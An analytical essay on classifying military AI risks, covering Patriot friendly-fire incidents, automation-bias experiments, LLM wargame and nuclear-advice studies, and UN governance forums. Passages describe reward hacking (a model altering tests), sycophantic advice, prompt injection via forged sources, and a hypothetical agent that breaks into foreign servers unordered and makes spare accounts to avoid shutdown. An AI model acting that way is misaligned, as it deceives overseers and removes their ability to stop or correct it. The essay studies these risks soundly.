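Puscas's main military example of misplaced trust is the Patriot batteries that killed two British airmen and an American pilot during the invasion of Iraq. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described Patriot as having automated operations that a human can override. A person must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless a person stops it.

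*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence, thinks the mode made sense for Safeguard because its users would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in cluttered skies where it must distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft.

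On 23 March 2003, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence, and a British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody died. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

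The last shootdown happened even though commanders had, after the first, kept the launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the Navy jet.

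*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, counts the three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. Hawley counts two shootdowns in 11 engagements. With so few engagements, the exact rate matters less than how friendly fire happened repeatedly within two weeks.

Investigators spread the blame widely:

- An Army board criticised training built on "rote drills" and recommended a reprimand for the officer who had readied the launchers. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.
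- The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a series of human and machine failures in 2005. The system for telling friend from foe had performed poorly, as it had in exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control.
- The Army Research Laboratory examined the crews at the request of the Army's air defence chief, who worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The laboratory agreed that the Army had trusted the system naively. After reviewing 20 years of Patriot's development, however, it warned against putting too much blame on operators.

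*Machine Failing* traces the problem back to the way the Army bought software. Raytheon collected operators' feedback only when development was nearly complete and large changes were expensive. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. The Army had missed a similar chance in 1991, when a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew that the software lost precision when it ran for a long time, and had written a fix, but they didn't expect crews to go so long without restarting it.

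This history makes it hard to accept Puscas's statement that in 2003 "the system did not fail, technically speaking". The software may have followed its code, but the friend-or-foe identification failed. The shootdowns therefore belong under both safety and human-machine interaction, which her scheme allows. An army that classified them only under human-machine interaction would retrain its crews and keep the faulty equipment.

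It is also unclear how much of the crews' behaviour was automation bias, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence apart from the machine's. *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably couldn't have done much better, because they would have had the same minute to decide and the same poor information. The case that the organisation was biased is stronger. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on automatic mode, and a member of the later investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

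Keeping people in charge doesn't remove the danger. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues point out that the Navy, unlike the Army with Patriot, trained its crews to be sceptical of automation. *Machine Failing* again puts more blame on design. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, so that their queries about the old number returned data on an American plane that was landing.

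After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks before launches and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Patriot's software in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written, so the case is better evidence about people working with automation than about systems that learn from data.

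### An experiment in nine countries

Accident reports can't show how common automation bias is, because investigators study the cases that went wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) instead tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

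Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and the picture hid some or all of the aircraft's features. After they answered, most rounds offered advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and respondents could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things:

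- whether the adviser was a human or an AI;
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through them;
- whether the advice was right or wrong.

Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted them half the time, however accurate they were. In that case, they may have switched to the advised answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

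The study's main finding is that the chance of changing an answer after AI advice first rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with more, and 16 per cent for those at the top of the scale. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

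Other results were more intuitive. People changed their answers more often in harder rounds and after advice from a well-tested adviser. Those who got every practice round right followed AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. A well-tested human persuaded more people than a well-tested AI, but when the adviser was still in training, people were more likely to follow the AI.

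The drop to 16 per cent looks less certain than the rise. The study's published coefficients give that figure for a score of 1 on the background scale, but the highest score was 0.86. At that score, the same model gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for beginners. The evidence therefore suggests that reliance on AI peaks among people with some background and then declines, but it does not show that experts rely on it less than beginners do.

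Changing an answer can also be a good use of advice, as when someone drops a wrong answer for a right one. Among people who did badly in practice and had little background in AI, only about half of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements, which is what chance would produce. Among those who did badly in practice but had the most background, the share was nearly 70 per cent. Experience seems to help people judge when to follow a machine, which matters more than how often they follow it.

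Horowitz and Kahn, who published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, argue that the public is a fair substitute for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft. The substitution is reasonable for studying a basic tendency, but a missile crew has months of training and may die if it hesitates. The respondents also gave their own answer before seeing any advice, whereas a Patriot crew starts from the computer's classification. Where time allows, armies could follow the experiment and ask officers to record their own judgement before they see the computer's.

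### The technical claims in 2026

Puscas wrote within a year of ChatGPT's release, and some of her technical claims have held up better than others. Brittleness is now a less complete description of language models, which can handle many requests that their developers never anticipated. She expected this change and noted that models that generalise better also need more safety testing. Brittleness still fits narrow programs, such as an image classifier small enough to run on a drone.

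ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy report, treats brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack as current problems in military AI. It calls them "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and recommends that the Pentagon certify systems before it awards a contract. The Patriot's history supports checking designs that early, though Hawley's account suggests certification would also have to cover the crews.

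Puscas expected badly specified goals to become a harder problem as training methods grew more complex. Developers still reward measurable results that only approximate what they want, which is the cause of reward hacking. For example, a coding model that earns points whenever its program passes a set of tests could learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the program.

Prompt injection has become more serious because models now act on what they read as well as answer questions about it. Puscas's judgement that language models "cannot grasp the reasoning processes that underlie intelligence work" has held up least well. A model that can disprove a conjecture that had been open for 80 years can follow a long argument. But a model that reasons well from a forged document can still reach a false conclusion, so better reasoning doesn't remove the security problem.

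The claims about people have changed least. Better software may even make automation bias harder to prevent, because an operator who sees a mistake every two years has less reason to stay alert than one who sees a mistake every week.

### A list without a ranking

Puscas acknowledges that the boundaries between her classes are not always clear and that risks in different classes reinforce each other. For example, an attacker may exploit a safety fault, and operators who trust the system too much may not notice. Overlap does little harm if officials are willing to give an incident several labels. A bigger problem for a ministry with a limited budget is that the taxonomy doesn't rank the risks, so the ministry can't use it to decide whether to fund tests in fog or a hotline first.

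A ministry can set some priorities without knowing how likely each risk is, by looking for weaknesses that make several dangers worse. Automation bias, for example, makes both accidental faults and deliberate attacks harder to catch, so better training would help against whichever turned out to be more common.

It can also work out how likely a risk would need to be to justify a measure:

break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (harm × share of the risk it removes)

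Suppose a notification scheme costs $1 million a year and would halve the chance of a clash that would cost $1 billion. The scheme is worth paying for if the yearly chance of a clash is above 0.2 per cent. Officials who can't agree whether the chance is 1 or 5 per cent can still agree to pay. This method works less well for nuclear war, where the harm is so large that almost any measure would seem worthwhile.

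Puscas deliberately did not rank the risks. She argues that confidence-building measures depend on common interests and that the states and others involved have to shape them, so her report offers a basis for discussion and leaves them to set the priorities. Papers that governments submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons in March 2023 support her reasoning. Russia listed weapons reaching terrorists, loss of control through technical failure or hacking, and mistakes by systems or operators. Pakistan was more concerned that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start and encourage pre-emptive strikes. If a UN researcher had ranked either government's concerns first, the other government would have had a reason to reject the whole taxonomy.

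The drawback is that states may choose the risks that are easiest to discuss. Most governments can agree that terrorists shouldn't have autonomous weapons, but few want to describe the software in their nuclear warning systems. Independent experts could publish their own ranking, as the specialists surveyed for the MIT AI Risk Initiative did for AI in general. Negotiators wouldn't have to accept it, but they would find it harder to leave out a highly ranked risk without giving a reason.

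## Risks from language models and AI agents

In 2023, the year Puscas published her taxonomy for diplomats, several companies that build AI helped to draw up a different list. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face took part, along with academics and think-tank researchers. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, name five ways in which these models could undermine the security of states:

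- accidents, in which an AI system malfunctions;
- inadvertent escalation, in which leaders or operators use a system inappropriately and make a situation worse;
- unintentional conflict, in which uncertainty about an algorithm's behaviour makes it harder for states to signal their intentions;
- the proliferation of weapons;
- interference with human diplomacy.

"Inadvertent escalation" here depends on the user's mistake, not on how the other side sees the act. A general who orders an attack because of a chatbot's bad advice would be escalating inadvertently even if the enemy understood the attack correctly. In Puscas's narrower sense, the general has escalated deliberately, based on a miscalculation.

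Most older schemes have no separate class for interference with diplomacy. In March 2022, a faked video showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. The workshop's participants expected harder cases, such as a faked official who can hold a conversation, or a series of forgeries released between real events to create a believable false history.

### One model, many uses

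Most schemes for classifying military AI assume that a system has one main purpose. A Patriot battery shoots down aircraft and missiles, so its testers know roughly what to test. A defence ministry could use the same language model to summarise intelligence, draft a plan, look for flaws in a rival's network and write propaganda for a foreign audience. The summary and the plan create a risk of miscalculation, the search for flaws could provoke a crisis, and the propaganda is interference with diplomacy. The model fits no single class, so a ministry that classified it at purchase would learn little about its risks.

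A foundation model's abilities may be unclear when a ministry buys it because, as Shoker and colleagues point out, developers often discover them only by testing the model after training. UN talks on conventional weapons deal with things that states have identified as weapons, which leaves out most generative AI. By contrast, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) covers how advances in civilian AI could endanger international peace and how responsible innovation could reduce the danger.

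Companies usually make the models. A government can tell its rivals about its missile tests, but it may not know how a company tested a model, and it can't promise that the next version will behave the same way. Shoker and colleagues therefore want companies as well as governments to carry out confidence-building measures, such as sharing incident reports and testing models together. They see one advantage in this: companies can share research into making models safer, and often do, without giving away research into making them more capable, because the two are largely separate.

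Company rules offer limited protection against military use of language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all prohibited military uses of their models in early 2024. Other companies, including Palantir and Scale AI, were already building military decision systems based on language models for the US government. A company can also change its rules without consulting foreign governments.

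### From a wrong summary to a wrong decision

Reading and summarising documents is the most ordinary use of a language model, and it may also be the use most likely to cause a miscalculation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. They warn that a model may invent or omit facts and cannot detect when important context is missing.

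Suppose the officer's file contains 300 reports, one of which says that the troops will return to barracks on Friday. The model's two-page summary omits it. An analyst who has read only the summary writes that there is no sign of a withdrawal. In the commander's briefing, this becomes "the deployment appears permanent". The government sends reinforcements, and the other side mistakes this for preparations to attack. Everyone who relied on the summary, directly or indirectly, acted reasonably on the information they had. An omission is harder to catch than a false claim, because a suspicious reader can check a claim but has no reason to look for a report that the summary never mentions.

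A language model's error becomes more persuasive when several agencies repeat it. Suppose leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack, and then an agency sends them a report that is three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to 25 per cent. Independent reports of the same strength from two other agencies should raise it to 50 and then 75 per cent. But if all three agencies relied on the same model's summary, the second and third reports add no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 25 per cent. Allies who buy the same model could make the same mistake by treating each other's agreement as confirmation.

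Language models can add to the risk by sounding more certain than the evidence warrants. A human analyst who is unsure usually sounds unsure, whereas a language model can write just as fluently about a rumour as about a photograph. Asking the model for a probability helps only if its probabilities are accurate, meaning that events it rates at 90 per cent happen about nine times in ten. An army can check this for predictions about supply convoys, which arrive or fail to arrive every day, but wars are too rare for the same check.

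Models can also agree too readily with the people who use them. Developers train them partly by rewarding answers that human raters like, and people tend to like answers that support what they already believe. An officer who asks "What suggests that this exercise is cover for an attack?" will get a list of suspicious details, while one who asks what the exercise is for might get routine explanations from the same file. The model can thus repeat a leader's assumption in a form that looks like independent analysis.

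An enemy can exploit a language model's weaknesses without tampering with the model. It could put a forged order on a website that the model searches, or publish many articles that agree with one another so that the model reports a false consensus. The forgery could be classified as misuse of AI or as ordinary deception, and a government's decision to act on it as a miscalculation. Tracing the model's summary back to its sources might prevent this, but better cybersecurity would not.

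People may withhold a correct judgement because they trust a machine more than themselves. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the commander of a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, had correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian. According to Shoker and colleagues, he kept this to himself because he trusted the Vincennes's Aegis system more than his own judgement.

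### The first wargames with language models

Researchers began to test how language models handle crises soon after ChatGPT appeared. Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each of five models in each of three scenarios, one of which began with no conflict.

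The researchers scored each action by severity. A peaceful step counted −2, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear strike 60, so it took 30 peaceful steps to cancel one nuclear strike. No model's scores fell significantly over the 14 days in any scenario. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. All the models built up their armed forces, and escalation often came suddenly.

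Among the models with safety training, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. They made up about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training. Its output included this explanation for one strike: "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to escalate from books on international relations, which cover how crises grow much more than how they end. They did not test this, and they describe their study as a proof of concept.

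Without human players for comparison, nobody could tell whether the models were unusually aggressive. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the fictional crisis, Chinese militia boats surrounded an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The players advised the US president, first on when the fleet could fire and then on what to do after an AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models simulated 80 games for each set-up.

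| Model | Actions, out of 21, that it chose about as often as the experts did |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 9 |

GPT-3.5 matched the experts on more actions than the two more capable models did, but it isn't necessarily the best adviser. It was the most willing of the three to fire on the Chinese boats, and became even more willing when the researchers added the president's orders, which included avoiding escalation. "About as often" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could have missed a moderate one.

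The models were worst at imitating disagreement. Their results hardly changed when the researchers described every player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath", and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". This is directly relevant to the risk of miscalculation, because part of a planning staff's value is that its officers can object to a plan.

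Some of the escalation was easy to reduce. Elbaum and Panter repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral that had little safety training. When they told it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and nuclear strikes stopped. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, reduced the score by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. However, they tested only one model, ran each version ten times and didn't measure whether the more peaceful countries achieved their aims. The large effect of one added instruction also suggests that a different instruction might increase escalation.

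### Nuclear crises in 2026

All of those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three much stronger models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. Some scenarios had a deadline.

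| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude the one game each model played against itself. The last column is based on how high players went on a ladder of actions. The ladder ranks a threat of strategic nuclear attack above the use of tactical weapons, so the column may include players who made threats but never fired.

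Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It was restrained in open-ended crises and lost every game against the other models, but it reached the tactical nuclear level in every game with a deadline. A tester who had tried only open-ended crises would have judged it safe. Payne admits that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

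In more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minor gesture to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne's games also show miscalculation unusually clearly. In one, Claude had nearly won with one turn left before the deadline. In its private assessment, it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war. Both models had noted the relevant facts but drew the wrong forecast from them, so better intelligence would not have helped them much.

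The game's rules explain some of the aggression. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding made losing more likely. The rules don't explain all of it, because when GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

Payne also added accidents, in which the program replaced a player's action with a more extreme one and told only that player, so the opponent could not know the escalation was accidental. Accidents affected 86 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step, a final nuclear warning in one and a campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and an accident raised it to all-out war.

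A larger study found less alarming results on nuclear use but worrying results on the models' consistency. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for CSIS and Scale AI, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They tested eight models from American and Chinese developers, varying which real country the model was advising and repeating every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

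In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Recommendations to threaten their use were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Asking again often produced a different answer:

| Model | Same answer all five times | Nuclear option in some runs but not in others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
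| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Requiring five identical answers is a strict test, since a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would pass about 44 per cent of the time. But across all the models, about a third of the escalation questions produced no more than three matching answers out of five. A commander who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

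The models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). This gap could reflect prejudice in the training data or real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues don't claim to know which. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for three of them, by four to eight percentage points.

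The language a model works in can have a much larger effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game. The model advised a nuclear power against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and no means of retaliation, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or morality. In a version where the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the instructions in English but specified the reasoning language, the model recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs with English reasoning and 37 per cent with Japanese. Two allies who ask the same model the same question in different languages could therefore receive different advice.

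All three studies used GPT-5.2. It recommended a nuclear launch in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, but in fewer than 2 per cent of the answers that Jensen and colleagues collected on escalation. In Payne's games, it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. Touchent had made a launch free of risk and told the model that its leaders expected to win, which explains much of the gap. Because the setup affects the results this much, no single percentage describes how readily a model recommends nuclear weapons.

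### From simulated leaders to real commanders

These experiments are good at finding weaknesses. One game is enough to refute a claim that a model never escalates, and a few repeated questions can reveal that its advice is unstable. They can't supply the probability that a model will help to start a war, partly because none of them tested what people do with a model's advice. A commander has other advisers, knows things that are not in the prompt and will have to live with the result. The risk from advice depends on two probabilities:

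P(bad decision through bad advice) = P(bad advice) × P(commander accepts it, given that it is bad)

Wargames between models measure how often a model gives bad advice, but not how often commanders accept it. Suppose one model gives bad advice 10 per cent of the time, but its mistakes are so obvious that commanders accept only one in 20. Another gives bad advice 2 per cent of the time, but commanders have come to trust it and accept half of that advice. The second model gives bad advice a fifth as often but leads to twice as many bad decisions, 1 per cent against 0.5 per cent. Rivera and colleagues worried that officers might approve a model's proposals with so little thought that the model would in effect be in charge. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment on identifying aircraft measured how often people follow a machine, but its subjects were members of the public with seconds to answer. Jensen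 and colleagues list the effect of advice on human decisions as a subject for future research.

Fixed answer choices are another weakness. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an option. On arms control, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation. The original question allowed only cooperation or refusal, so it probably made the models look less cooperative than they would be in a conversation. Jensen and colleagues also recommend testing the complete system that would give real advice, including its instructions, documents and search tools, and not just the model.

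The results still justify some precautions. A planning staff could ask a model an important question several times, in different words, and show the commander how much the answers varied. It could also ask for the best case against the recommended action, since the models seem poor at disagreeing unless asked to. Neither step would help if the commander had too little time to read the answers.

### Does loss of control need its own class?

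A bad answer from an AI adviser has no further effect until someone acts on it, whereas agentic AI can act without waiting for a person. UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025) defines agentic AI as AI designed to pursue objectives and take action autonomously to achieve them, as well as to analyse information. An agent might plan a task, use other software, check the results and change its plan over hundreds of steps. In February 2026, at an international summit on military AI in Spain, Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI addressed whether agents pose fundamentally new challenges, a question that matters for any taxonomy. UNIDIR's *Agentic AI and International Security* (November 2026) examines the capabilities of such systems, their risks to international peace and security, and possible safeguards.

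In a hypothetical case, a navy tells an agent to keep a port's computer network running during a cyberattack. The agent traces the attack to servers in a neighbouring country, breaks into them and shuts them down, although nobody ordered the break-in or misused the agent. It also creates spare accounts for itself so that it can continue if someone closes the first one. The neighbour discovers a foreign intrusion in its network.

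One answer is to class this as an accident, since RAND already counts troops who go beyond their leaders' intentions under accidental escalation, and an agent that exceeds its instructions resembles them. The length of a task alone doesn't require a new class either. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, which is a serious but ordinary reliability problem. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, likewise discusses agents largely under familiar headings, such as strategic stability, proliferation and malicious use, and escalation.

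The neighbouring government can't examine the agent's internal workings. It needs to know whether the other government ordered the intrusion and whether the intrusion has stopped, and existing procedures for accidents address both questions. A separate class of risk might also give governments a new excuse for intrusions.

The other answer is that "accident" suggests a fault, and the agent may not have one, since every step it took served the goal it was given. Engineers who looked for a malfunction might find nothing to repair, and more accurate software could have broken into the servers faster. Accidents also tend to end on their own, as when a stray missile lands, whereas an agent keeps working, and the spare accounts make it harder to stop. The remedies are different too: limits on what the agent may access, records of its actions, and a way to shut it down that it can't alter. A ministry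 that classified the case as an accident might order more tests and overlook these remedies.

Multiple agents could be even harder to manage than one. SIPRI warns that agents interacting on a large scale may be difficult to predict and control, and that attackers may be able to manipulate them. In *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares fears that armed forces will deploy systems they don't fully understand in conditions they can't fully control.

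Loss of control can be a separate class in one part of a taxonomy and not in another if the taxonomy, like Puscas's, separates the sources of risk from their effects. It should be its own class of source, alongside safety faults and cyberattacks, because addressing it requires its own engineering. It doesn't need a separate class among the effects between states, because a neighbouring state faces the same danger of escalation whatever the cause.

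The class would need a narrow definition, or it would include every accident that involves an agent. The clearest test is whether the operators tried to stop the system and failed. A drone that keeps flying because it has lost its radio link would count, even if its software is simple, but an agent that makes a bad mistake and stops when told to would not. Investigators could apply this test using records of commands and responses, without determining the system's goal. Governments would also find it harder to use loss of control as an excuse, because they would have to show when they gave the order to stop.

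## How the United Nations divides the subject

The United Nations discusses civilian AI, autonomous weapons and other military AI in separate bodies. These bodies have different members and voting rules, so the classification of an AI system affects who hears a complaint about it and what they can do. If a navy's AI agent broke into a neighbouring country's servers, for example, the neighbour's diplomats would have to decide what kind of AI was involved before raising the matter at the UN.

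### Civilian and military AI

In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. The Assembly limited both to non-military uses of AI. This keeps arguments about weapons out of the two bodies, but general-purpose models don't fit the division well. A hospital and an army may use the same language model to summarise documents. The panel can study how often the model omits important facts when it summarises medical records, but not when it summarises intelligence reports.

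The boundary is also unclear from the military side. UNIDIR ran five regional consultations on military AI during 2025. Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, reports that participants asked what the "military domain" is and whether it includes an army's office software. Some from Latin America and the Caribbean pointed out that their region has no conflicts between states, so their armed forces mainly do other work, such as building airports. Some participants suggested borrowing from the International Criminal Court, which looks more at what something does than at its formal label. Under that test, a translation program would be civilian when a soldier books a hotel with it and military when it translates intercepted radio messages. The test suits a court, which examines one act at a time, but a diplomatic body needs to know in advance what is on its agenda.

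Some governments want the UN to do more on either military or non-military AI than on the other. Russia, for example, has opposed the Assembly's work on military AI. But it proposed a draft on non-military AI, as Aleshin (2026) reported for the state broadcaster Vesti in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The United States and the European Union objected to it, but the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved it on 25 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). In the vote, 79 states were in favour and 57 against, while 47 abstained. Russia's deputy ambassador presented the draft as a defence of developing countries against a monopoly by a few states and companies.

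### Autonomous weapons and other military AI

Autonomous weapons come under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the treaty's members committed in November 2026 to developing rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. According to CNA's article of the same title (2026), opposition from the United States and Russia left open whether the rules will be legally binding.

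A drone that finds and attacks a tank by itself is a matter for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Maven Smart System, which can help an officer pick out the same tank, is covered by the General Assembly's newer talks on other military AI. If the officer approves the target within seconds, people near the tank face nearly the same danger in both cases.

The two forums also reach decisions differently. The Convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The Assembly decides by majority and can start talks that major powers oppose, but its resolutions aren't binding and those powers can refuse to take part. A government that gets a system classed as a weapon can therefore pursue a treaty through the Convention, but any other member can block it.

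The Assembly itself considers military AI in several separate texts. On 1 December 2025, it voted on three of them:

| Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (resolution 80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the military domain (resolution 80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118 | 9 | 44 |

Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States cast the five votes against resolution 80/58, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The same five countries and Belarus opposed the text on autonomous weapons. China abstained on that text but neither opposed nor abstained on the broader resolution 80/58.

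The nuclear resolution demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, among them Britain and France, which had not opposed either of the other two resolutions. Both had already pledged to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so their votes are weak evidence that they want automation. But the votes do suggest that a state can support general talks on military AI and still object when the subject is its own nuclear forces.

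### Five named risks

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, as the UN disarmament office's overview records. South Korea and the Netherlands led both that text and its successor, 80/58. The two resolutions name the same main risks:

- an arms race;
- miscalculation;
- a lower threshold for conflict;
- escalation;
- acquisition by non-state actors.

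Sources disagree about the dates, partly because each text goes through two votes. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and also includes every member state, approves a draft before the full Assembly adopts it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, dates the first resolution to 6 November 2024, when the committee voted. For 80/58, the meeting page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) gives 1 December 2025, but the office's invitation to governments, UNODA (2026), gives 5 December. The earlier date is correct, because the Assembly adopted 80/57 at the same meeting, and the official text of that resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), shows that it was adopted on 1 December and issued on 5 December.

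The five risks would make a poor taxonomy because they follow no single principle. An arms race is a structural risk, miscalculation is a kind of bad decision, escalation is a consequence, and the last item refers to an actor. One incident could involve all five. But states voted for the list as a set of shared worries, and a looser list is easier to agree on.

The resolution on autonomous weapons lists almost the same risks. As quoted by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, it names an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and proliferation to non-state actors, and adds humanitarian crises. So the UN divides the subject by type of technology rather than by risk. Two sets of diplomats discuss much the same dangers, one for autonomous weapons and the other for the rest of military AI. Each can miss part of a danger that involves both, such as when a targeting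 program sends its choices to an autonomous drone.

The United States voted for the first resolution and against the second. Its delegation said in 2025 that the text risked taking an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The delegation was objecting to the forum and what it might become, so its statement does not show what the American government thinks of the five risks.

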